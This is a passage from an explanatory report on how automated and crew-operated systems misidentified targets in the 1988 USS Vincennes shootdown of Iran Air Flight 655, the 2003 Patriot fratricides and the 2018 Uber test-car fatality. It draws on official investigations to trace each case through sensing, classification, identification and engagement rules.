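# Misidentification in automated weapons and vehicles: the USS Vincennes, Patriot and Uber cases

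## What happened in the three cases, and how do such systems decide to act?

In an automated weapon or car, sensors detect an object, software or a crew member labels it, for example as a "missile" or "bicycle", and a rule turns the label into an action. Misidentification means acting on a wrong label, either about what the object is or whose side it is on. As a result, a weapon may attack civilians, or its own or allied forces, which soldiers call fratricide, and a car may fail to brake. Official investigators have reconstructed three such cases in detail, from 1988, 2003 and 2018.

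### The three cases

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the southern Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The airliner, an Airbus A300, had left Bandar Abbas in Iran seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The main record of the case is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

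Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq war of 2003. On 23 March, Kuwait time, a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base and killed both crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing a military summary, reports that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee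 that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the jet was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile, a short-range missile on a ballistic path and Patriot's main target in that war.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, the hardware and software that performed the whole driving task while an operator at the wheel supervised. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle,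 an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

### From sensor to action

A cruiser, a missile battery and a car all process information in much the same order: sensing, tracking, classification, identification, engagement logic and action.

Sensing is the raw detection of objects. The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries relied on radar, while Uber's car combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tracking joins successive detections of one object into a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. On the Vincennes, each track had a number, and an operator who selected it could see its course, speed, altitude, range and any radio code received from the aircraft.

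Classification determines what kind of object a track is. Patriot's computer compared the track's flight profile with stored criteria, and Uber's software combined evidence from its three kinds of sensor. Aegis did not determine aircraft types, so the Vincennes crew did this themselves.

Identification is the judgment of whether a track is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. It differs from judging what kind of object the track is, since a friendly bomber and an enemy bomber may be the same kind of aircraft. But the first judgment can be skipped once the second is made. If a battery's computer labels a track as a missile heading for the battery, hardly anyone will go on to ask whether the missile is friendly. Uber's car had no enemies to identify, so the corresponding step was predicting the object's path, which depended heavily on the object's label. The software expected an object labeled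 "vehicle" in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an object labeled "other" as stationary.

Engagement logic is the set of rules, in software or written procedure, that determines whether a labelled track leads to a launch, braking or a decision to carry on.

### A correct rule with a wrong input

A hypothetical example shows how an error passes down this chain. Suppose a missile battery's computer has a test that classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flies faster than 200 metres per second, is losing height, points within five degrees of the battery's radar and sends no identification code. The computer also has a rule to fire at any track classified this way that will arrive within 60 seconds.

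A friendly jet with a dead transponder appears on the radar 24 kilometres away, flying at 240 metres per second. It has just begun its descent towards a runway behind the battery. The radar measures its position and speed correctly, but the jet meets all four conditions of the test, so the computer labels it an anti-radiation missile. Only the enemy would aim such a weapon at this radar, so the track also counts as hostile. Forty seconds later the jet is 14.4 kilometres away, which is 60 seconds' flight at its speed, so the rule applies and the battery fires.

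No other component broke down after the transponder failed. The system first labeled an object, then used a rule to choose an action based on the label. The rule was sound, since it was to fire at missiles and hold fire for aircraft. But the system had labeled the jet a missile, so the rule's output was to fire. An engineer who tested only the rule, on correctly labeled tracks, would pass it every time.

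The jet would have been saved if its transponder had worked, if the test had required a speed that only missiles reach, or if the crew had waited a few seconds, until the jet turned to line up with the runway and no longer pointed at the radar. The last two changes carry risks, because a narrower test may miss a real missile and waiting leaves less time to stop one. The figures here are made up, but the outline is close to the Ministry of Defence's reconstruction of what happened to the Tornado.

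### Identification friend or foe

The identification code in the example is part of identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a radio query, and a transponder in the aircraft answers with a code. The queries come in several modes. Modes I, II and IV are military. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, because air traffic controllers track them with it, and a transponder can also report the aircraft's altitude along with it. Mode IV is encrypted, which makes it hard for an enemy to imitate. All coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used Mode I, which is unencrypted.

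A valid Mode IV reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The Ministry of Defence concluded that one such reply from the Tornado would have prevented its classification as a missile and the Patriot launch. A Mode III reply is much weaker evidence because any aircraft can send one. Flight 655 sent Mode III replies from take-off until the missiles struck, but US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft send them too, and also fly along commercial air routes. Even a military reply can mislead if the operator attaches it to the wrong track. The crew of the Vincennes linked a momentary Mode II code to Flight 655, which never sent one, and the US Department of Defense thought that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

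Silence is even weaker evidence. An enemy may stay silent, as Iranian fighters did when they threatened US ships in April 1988, and a missile has no transponder. But silence can also have innocent causes, and two of them contributed to the Tornado's loss. Its transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown the crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode I codes, so it could not use the other mode that might have identified the Tornado as friendly. An airliner has no military transponder, so it is silent in the military modes even when everything works. IFF can therefore confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply cannot confirm that it is hostile.

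How strongly a missing transponder reply suggests an enemy depends on the ratio of friendly to hostile traffic. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Board also counted some 41,000 coalition flights, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If, for illustration, one flight in a thousand had a dead transponder, there would be 41 silent friendly flights, more than four for every missile. A crew that treated every silent track as hostile would be wrong most of the time, even though 99.9 per cent of transponders worked.

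A ship's crew cannot know whether an aircraft has heard a spoken warning unless the aircraft replies or turns away. The Vincennes challenged Flight 655 repeatedly on the military and international distress frequencies and received no reply. The US Department of Defense judged that the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the international frequency, and that the warnings used at the time did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

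### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders from a military command on when and against what its units may use force. For self-defence, they commonly distinguish a hostile act, which is an attack that has already begun, from hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent attack. After an Iraqi aircraft struck the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules and a reminder that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Almost all of the text of the revised rules is missing from the public version of the investigation. Under the part that remains, the captain's primary responsibility is to defend his ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack.

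Both grounds for force arose on the morning of 3 July 1988. The Iranian gunboats had fired at the Vincennes's helicopter, whose crew saw the flashes and could identify the boats responsible. Flight 655 had not fired, and the ship's crew inferred its supposed intent from its label, its course towards the ship and its failure to answer. That judgment therefore depended on the earlier steps of the chain in a way that the response to the gunboats did not.

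Investigators usually judge compliance by the information the commander had, so a finding that a crew followed the rules doesn't establish that the target was correctly identified or that the rules were adequate. The US Department of Defense found the attack on Flight 655 within the rules "based upon the information presented to Captain Rogers", the ship's commanding officer. The Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. But it also listed those rules among the contributory factors, because they were not robust enough to keep a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that had been classified as a missile.

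Uber's engineers wrote rules comparable to military rules of engagement. They defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software followed a separate procedure in which the human operator was the main safeguard.

### Where the person stands

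The easiest way to distinguish the degrees of human control is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In manual operation, nothing happens, because the person makes the decision and carries it out, even if a machine supplies the data. Where a person must approve each action, the machine prepares and proposes it but does not act without approval. Where the machine acts unless stopped, the action goes ahead. This last arrangement is a form of supervisory control, in which the machine does the task and a person watches and may intervene.

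The Vincennes was closest to manual operation, since crew members supplied the label and the captain turned the firing key. But human organisations also use versions of the other arrangements. Captain Rogers practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. He also sought his superior's agreement before he fired. The superior had no usable live data link to the ship, so he received only the label and had no means of correcting it. He agreed on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft.

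Patriot is harder to place. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to engage, so a human decision did stand between label and launch. Yet the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned in training to trust the software. (When the Ministry of Defence writes that the battery was operating autonomously, it means that the crew lacked a direct link to battalion headquarters, not that the machine fired on its own.)

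Uber's car drove itself, and the operator could take over at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. While inattention to a weapon that fires unless stopped lets a launch go ahead, inattention in the Uber car meant that nobody braked in time in an emergency.

### The claim to test

One explanation for all three cases is that the engagement or braking logic behaved as designed but acted on wrongly classified inputs. Official findings partly support this. Fogarty's investigation concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Patriot battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement. The NTSB noted that Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. If this explanation is right, the remedy is mainly better classification, and the rules for firing and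 braking can stay roughly as they are.

The claim that the logic worked "as designed" can mean that it did what its specification required, or that the specification suited the conditions in which people used it. In the invented example, the logic met its specification, but the specification was unsuitable because the test was too broad for use with many friendly jets in the air. The claim also implies that a correct label would have led to a different act. That needs checking separately, because the logic that acts on a wrong label can have faults of its own.

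The claim may fit some of the cases better than others. On the Vincennes, the computer held largely accurate data and the crew applied the wrong label. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. The Patriot software itself produced the wrong label. In Uber's car the labels were also wrong, but the braking logic included a deliberate one-second delay that would have applied in an emergency whatever the label.

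## How did the crew of the Vincennes come to identify an airliner as a fighter?

The crew members who used Aegis's data to identify Flight 655 as an F-14 sat in the Vincennes's combat information centre, the room from which the captain directs a fight. The ship's computers taped the radar's measurements and most of the operators' button presses, and Navy analysts judged the data as good as any they had worked with. The crew's testimony, given from memory, disagrees with the tapes on most of the points that made the aircraft look hostile.

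Investigators for the US Department of Defense could not recover from the tapes what the captain and his senior advisers had called up on their own consoles. The internal voice circuit that carried reports between operators does not appear on the list of circuits the ship recorded, so testimony is the main evidence for what the crew said to one another.

### The seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 0647Z (Z marks universal time, three and a half hours behind Iran's), 27 minutes late. The Vincennes had opened fire on the gunboats four minutes earlier. The table gives distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres) and speeds in knots (nautical miles per hour).

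| Time | Flight 655 | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 0648Z | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 0649Z | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 0650Z | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor announces a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
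| 0651Z | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The ship reports an F-14 to its superior; an officer suggests an airliner |
| 0652Z | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain holds fire |
| 0653Z | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The captain decides to fire |
| 0654:05Z | Just under 12 miles, above 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key |
| 0654:22Z | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile leaves the ship |
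| 0654:43Z | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The missile hits |

The tapes recorded only one transponder code from the aircraft, Mode III code 6760. The airliner was still climbing towards its assigned altitude of 14,000 feet when the missile struck. It was 3.35 miles west of the centre line of an airway that extended ten miles to either side. The ship's written report that evening instead described an aircraft sending Mode II code 1100 and Mode III code 6675, and descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

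There is little doubt that the airliner was climbing. The ship's radar measured the climb, and the airliner's transponder separately transmitted altitude readings that rose steadily to 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft climb.

The crew was right that the airliner was accelerating, as the table shows, but the plane never came near 445 knots. Its true speed could not have shown whether it was an airliner or a fighter, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400.

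### What the crew expected

Under a standing order, operators labeled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", regardless of what the aircraft had done. Any airliner from Bandar Abbas therefore started with that label and kept it until somebody found a reason to change it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later undertook to have the order corrected.

Military and civil aircraft shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas. Iran had moved at least one F-14 there on 25 June, and F-14s had flown patrols from it every day since. On 2 July USS Halsey had warned one away. Intelligence reports predicted some kind of attack on US forces over the 4 July weekend, and in April Iranian fighters had taken off from the same field during a sea battle with US ships. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian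 military aircraft and two were airliners.

According to another order, suicide attack was the most serious threat, and the attacker would probably be a craft which "appears to be operating in a 'normal' manner up to the point of attack". Flight 655 stayed in its airway, sent a civil code and climbed steadily, but a crew that took the order seriously could not treat any of this as proof that the aircraft was harmless.

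The Vincennes had never been in combat, and it had missed two of the usual exercises for the Gulf because it was deployed in a hurry. In May, off the Philippines, its crew had practised picking out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic. But they had told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, which does not help to identify an airliner.

The crew had an airline timetable, and the identification supervisor looked at it when the track appeared. The only timetable the US command in the Gulf had sent its ships listed Flight 655 for Sundays at 0620Z, and 3 July was a Sunday. But the aircraft was nearly half an hour late, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited the mismatch as one of the reasons it was suspicious.

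Meanwhile the gun battle was getting harder to manage. A round jammed in the forward gun at 0650Z. To keep the after gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft to the west turned towards the ship, as an aircraft guiding an attack might. Its crew had answered a challenge a few minutes earlier, saying they were on a search mission and would keep clear.

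### The Mode II reading

At about 0650Z the identification supervisor told everyone on the internal circuit that the aircraft was a possible F-14. He had seen a Mode II reply with the code 1100 on a remote control indicator, a display separate from the main tracking screen. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code.

Flight 655 almost certainly did not send the Mode II reply. The aircraft had left the factory with a standard civil transponder, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II. The ship's main computer, which assigned each reply to a track, held only a Mode III code for Flight 655.

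According to the investigators, the indicator could show a code from the wrong aircraft. To question an aircraft, an operator selected, or "hooked", its symbol on his screen. This set a range gate, a filter that accepted replies only from around a certain place. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor hooked Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft parked there had answered in Mode II, the indicator would have displayed its code, and the supervisor could easily have mistaken it for the airliner's.

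The curve of the Earth normally blocks signals to a ship from an aircraft on the ground more than 40 miles away. But layers of air near the surface can form ducts that trap radio waves and carry them beyond the horizon. The Joint Electronic Warfare Center in Texas used weather data from the ship to calculate that there was one duct up to about 485 feet that day and another up to about 78 feet. The radar tapes confirmed that signals were travelling unusually far.

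The tapes establish the airliner's true code, how long the supervisor kept the track hooked, and the ducting. The gate's behavior is known from the equipment's design. The evidence that the supervisor saw code 1100 comes from memory, but the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator and an air controller also recalled seeing it. Another operator recalled a single Mode II reply, but placed it at a range of 20 miles, about two minutes after the supervisor's announcement.

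The investigators suggested that the signal came from a C-130 transport or an F-4 or F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but they never identified the aircraft. Crist called the idea plausible but conceded that nobody could verify it. The timing also does not match closely. If the 90 seconds began at take-off, they ended at about 0649Z, roughly a minute before the announcement, although many of the times given for spoken reports are estimates.

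The investigators also considered confusion with an Iranian C-130, which was sending the Mode I code 11. An operator could mistake this for Mode II code 1100. But the ship's radar did not detect the C-130 taking off until after the Vincennes had launched its missiles. The C-130's signal may explain what some of the crew later remembered, but it is a poor explanation for an announcement made four minutes earlier.

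The crew may even have had an F-14 in mind before the code appeared. Several crew members believed they had heard a report of F-14s from the ship's signals-intelligence room, and others recalled hearing that Iranian aircraft had scrambled. The operator in that room denied reporting an F-14, but Rear Admiral Fogarty thought the first alarm had probably come from there. Crist put more weight on the supervisor, whose announcement he thought had made the identification authoritative.

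### From the supervisor to the captain

The label next reached the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on air tracks to the officers. He queried the aircraft's transponder again after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply. This should have raised doubts, but he still reported an F-14 over the air-defence radio net. Another operator added the tag "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screen.

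The label then reached the officer Captain Rogers relied on for the air picture. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, named him as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. Lustig told the captain and the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. He believed he had also heard the signals-intelligence room report an F-14, so the supervisor's announcement probably seemed to confirm what he already thought.

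Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, which he considered the most immediate danger, and had set his screen to show them. He did not usually read the data panel on his console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat.

Several people could have checked the label. The data panel on an air-defence console, called a character read-out, would have shown Flight 655 climbing and, according to the taped data, no Mode II code. The supervisor and the tactical information coordinator both had the track selected during the first minutes. Lustig had a panel directly in front of him, and Crist concluded, in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, that a quick look would have shown him the aircraft was climbing. Lustig testified that he had worked with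 the men who made the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

The ship's own anti-air warfare coordinator should have provided another check. But for operations in the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left the coordinator's post to an inexperienced man who had learned it on the job. The tapes show that this man pressed "engage" several times without first selecting a weapon. Another operator, who needed his authorisation before a radar could guide the missiles, pressed the request button more than 20 times before getting it. The reorganisation also made Lustig responsible for talking to the task force commander by radio, and Fogarty found that combining this with his other duties made it harder for Lustig to assess the aircraft himself.

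One officer questioned whether the aircraft was an F-14. At about 0651Z he saw it rising slowly at 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up from his place behind Captain Rogers and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room disputed that it was an F-14.

Two operators on the Sides reached the same view as this officer. They read the altitude and Mode III code and judged that the aircraft was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular service. Both remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided independently that the aircraft posed no threat to his ship, partly because of its path and partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. The investigators' chronology contains no message passing either opinion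 to the Vincennes.

The captain of the Sides was also reassured because nobody had detected radar emissions from the aircraft. Rogers noticed this too and held fire at 20 miles because of it, although Lustig had asked to engage. But the lack of emissions did not rule out an attack, since an F-14 can approach with its radar off, and Rogers eventually discounted it.

Lustig also thought that the aircraft had veered towards the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, which was fighting the gunboats alongside the Vincennes. The taped courses barely support this. Every course in the chronology lies between 202 and 211 degrees, and the aircraft was flying at 210 or 211 degrees when he believed that it turned. The crew noticed that it was off the centre line of its airway, which Rogers thought unusual because, in his experience, airliners kept close to the line. But it was well inside the airway, whose width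 the ship's large screen did not show.

### The warnings and the rules

Fogarty counted five warnings from the Vincennes on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, counted seven and four, according to UPI (1988). Its experts found that the airliner had no receiver for the military frequency, so at most four of the ship's calls could have reached the pilots. The US command in the Gulf had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency.

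The British frigate HMS Beaver recorded the ship's calls on the international frequency, so they were certainly made. They described an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed, sometimes with its altitude or position. On the military frequency the ship addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14", so those warnings repeated the misidentification. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing* that ICAO found only one request for identification was specifically coded for Flight 655. This was probably the last call, which came from the Sides and quoted the aircraft's Mode III code.

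Nobody has established why the pilots did not respond on the international frequency. UPI reported that they knew their airline required them to monitor it. Crowe called the failure negligent, whereas Fogarty had attributed it to their workload. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) describes the crew as properly qualified and gives no sign that they were unfit to fly. The US investigators never obtained the flight recorders, which might have explained why the pilots did not respond.

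The ship also had no practical way to overhear the pilots talking to air traffic control. Its one suitable radio was on the distress frequency, and changing the preset frequencies could take an hour. At about 0654Z, in the same minute that the captain turned the firing key, the pilot made a routine position report to Bandar Abbas.

A less censored release of the investigation contains more of the rules of engagement than the version published in 1988. The rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the aircraft had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Rogers relied on this exception, so the rules did not require him to prove that the aircraft was an F-14.

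Under supplementary orders, captains were to respond to an aircraft that ignored radio warnings by trying other ways of attracting its attention, such as locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares, flashing searchlights and firing warning shots. If a captain was confident that the aircraft had received the warning, and it kept coming, he could act in self-defence once he judged an attack imminent. The Vincennes illuminated Flight 655 with fire-control radar. A fighter pilot might have reacted to that, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects it. The investigators mentioned no flares or warning shots fired to get the aircraft's attention.

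These orders are hard to reconcile with what happened, because a captain who hears no reply has little reason to think his warning got through. Fogarty's finding that Rogers had followed the rules therefore depends heavily on the captain's right to judge for himself that an attack is imminent. Rogers also had little time. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute, Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's own missiles became less effective against targets closer than ten miles.

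Crowe argued that the F-14 label made little difference to the outcome, because without it the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci took the same position when he released the report. If they were right, the standing order about tracks from Iran mattered more than the false Mode II reading. But the task force commander listed the F-14 label first among his reasons for agreeing to the engagement, and the label gave the crew a definite identification to weigh against the suggestion that the aircraft was an airliner.

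### The report of a descent

The investigators concluded that Captain Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 0653:45Z. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was losing altitude. Lustig told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached it independently.

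Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists for help. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. They suggested that the coordinator's behaviour could be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously rejects or distorts information that does not fit. On this hypothesis, the coordinator would have perceived a dive because he was sure that an F-14 was attacking and expected an attacker to dive.

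Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The coordinator had already kept the F-14 label after his own check returned only a Mode III reply. His console would have shown the altitude rising while he reported it falling. He was agitated, broke in on the circuit whenever there was a gap, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The investigators also believed he regarded the anti-air warfare coordinator as weak and had begun to take the lead himself, which would help explain why others accepted his reports.

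But the timing does not fit this hypothesis well. The crew had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 0650Z, yet by the investigators' account the altitudes passed to the captain stayed correct for more than three minutes after that. If belief alone distorted the data, the distortion should have started earlier. Perhaps it began only with the stress of the approaching launch, but there is no evidence to test that idea, and the specialists said only that the hypothesis could seem to apply.

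The investigators also offered the simpler explanation that the coordinator may have mixed up range and altitude on his panel, or called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. He remembered an altitude of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at ten miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. If the coordinator had read out the range in miles as the altitude in thousands of feet, he would have reported the same rate of descent, with 11,000 feet at 11 miles, 10,000 at ten and 9,000 at nine. An ordinary slip can therefore account for the numbers, though the match does not prove that he made it.

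Some of the other recollections may be of the aircraft's real descent after the missile hit, misremembered as happening earlier. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, the figure in the ship's report that evening. On the tapes, the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell towards the sea. The investigators explained one air controller's memory this way, and the explanation may hold for others.

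Scenario fulfillment therefore explains why nobody corrected the report of a dive better than it explains how the report arose. A listener expecting an attack had little reason to question it, even if it began with a misread number. Lustig could have checked the report at a glance, but he accepted it.

It is also uncertain whether the report caused the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and at nine. According to the tapes, the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the ranges correctly, even his first report came a few seconds too late to influence Rogers. But Rogers listed the descent among his reasons for firing, and the investigators concluded that the first report preceded the decision by 20 to 30 seconds. Crist thought that Lustig's last report to Rogers may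 have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship.

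## Was the Aegis system at fault?

In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. On this view, the Vincennes case closely fits the explanation under test, because the crew misidentified the aircraft even though Aegis gave them correct data.

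The technical findings of the US Department of Defense mostly support him. The ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size from any angle, so they could not tell an Airbus from a fighter by its length. The computer automatically labelled some tracks "assumed enemy", but only those above 55,000 feet and moving at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 never came close to either figure, so the operators assigned its labels.

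Crowe gave the public a different account soon after the shootdown, announcing, according to the magazine Time, that Aegis had tracked the aircraft at 520 miles per hour, at 7,500 feet and descending. The speed, about 450 knots, and the altitude nearly match the figures in the ship's mistaken report that evening, so they probably came from the crew. *The System That Brought Down Flight 655* (Harper's, 1988) later blamed Aegis for mistaking a 176-foot airliner for a 63-foot fighter, getting its altitude wrong by some 3,000 feet and taking a climb for a descent. The tapes contradict the last two charges, and Aegis was never meant to tell aircraft types apart.

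When the finding of human error leaked, some people in Washington suspected the Navy of protecting Aegis, which its aircraft carriers depended on for defence. The crew of the Sides had also seen the climb shown on the tapes, which weakens that suspicion. Critics quoted by Time also argued that the Navy had never tested Aegis adequately and that the system suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf. Fogarty partly agreed with the last point, writing that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for use in the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

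A check in July found that, of the 16 phase shifters that steer the IFF antenna's beam, one had no output and another was below standard. According to testimony, the fault was not significant but could have let in occasional signals from outside the main beam. Fogarty concluded that no equipment fault had contributed to the shootdown.

A second oddity, harder to dismiss, is that no track set off an alert during the engagement. The computer had one rule to alert an operator to inbound aircraft between 45 and 55 miles away and another for those between 15 and 30 miles. Flight 655 appeared at 47 miles and flew through the inner band. Fogarty did not explain the lack of alerts. The published wording of the rules may leave out a condition, since censors removed other parts of the same list.

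### What the displays left out

Captain Rogers and his senior advisers followed the battle mainly on four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed each track as a symbol on a flat map, with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude in real time. Everyone could therefore see the tag "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol, but the evidence that the plane was climbing appeared only on the smaller panels at individual consoles.

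Those panels listed altitude as one number among about ten other items. During the last minute before Rogers turned the key, Flight 655 climbed from 11,230 to 12,370 feet, or about 190 feet every ten seconds. An officer had to check the number twice to see the climb. Two checks would have been enough to expose the false report of a descent, since an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile at Flight 655's speed would have dropped about 1,000 feet in ten seconds. But checking twice required a few seconds of undivided attention from people who were also fighting gunboats.

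Crowe and Defense Secretary Carlucci visited a mock-up of Aegis at Wallops Island, Virginia, and watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. Crowe then asked for "additional human engineering" on the displays. He wanted the Navy to examine a way for the large screens to show whether a track was ascending or descending. He also thought a captain should be able to separate crucial information from the rest and should not have to keep shifting his attention between displays.

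Fogarty made three recommendations about Aegis itself. He recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a setting to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft, which would have removed the most likely cause of the false Mode II reading. He also asked the Navy to find out why the internal voice circuit had deteriorated under heavy use. The ship had reserved that circuit for its warfare coordinators, but many other stations had connected to it, and the crew had to switch between it and a second circuit during the fighting.

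### The reused track number

Captain Rogers later gave an account in which Aegis contributed more directly to the false report of a descent. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), sets out this account, drawing on a lecture and interviews that Rogers gave between 1990 and 1992. Rogers called it only part of the explanation.

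Ships in the area shared track data over a radio link called Link 11, and each had its own block of four-digit track numbers. The Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474. The Sides detected the same aircraft and, after briefly dropping off the link, reported it as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. According to Rogers, nothing alerted the operators to the change.

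Rogers said that the destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, an American attack aircraft that was descending and gaining speed. The British destroyer HMS Manchester passed this track to the Vincennes over the link. When Flight 655 was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol. The console showed the A-6's data, and the operator reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

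The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step in Rogers's account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Aegis changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 | The tapes, at 0648Z |
| Another aircraft received the number 4474 | The tapes: at 0651Z HMS Manchester sent it as a friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east |
| Somebody on the Vincennes called up 4474 | The tapes: at 0652Z one operator selected it for five seconds, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots |
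| The other aircraft was descending | Rogers's account |
| Rogers asked about 4474 and heard the wrong aircraft's data | Rogers's account |

Fogarty concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred on the link, by which he meant that two aircraft had never shared track number 4131. His chronology records the reuse of 4474, so his conclusion does not contradict that part of Rogers's account.

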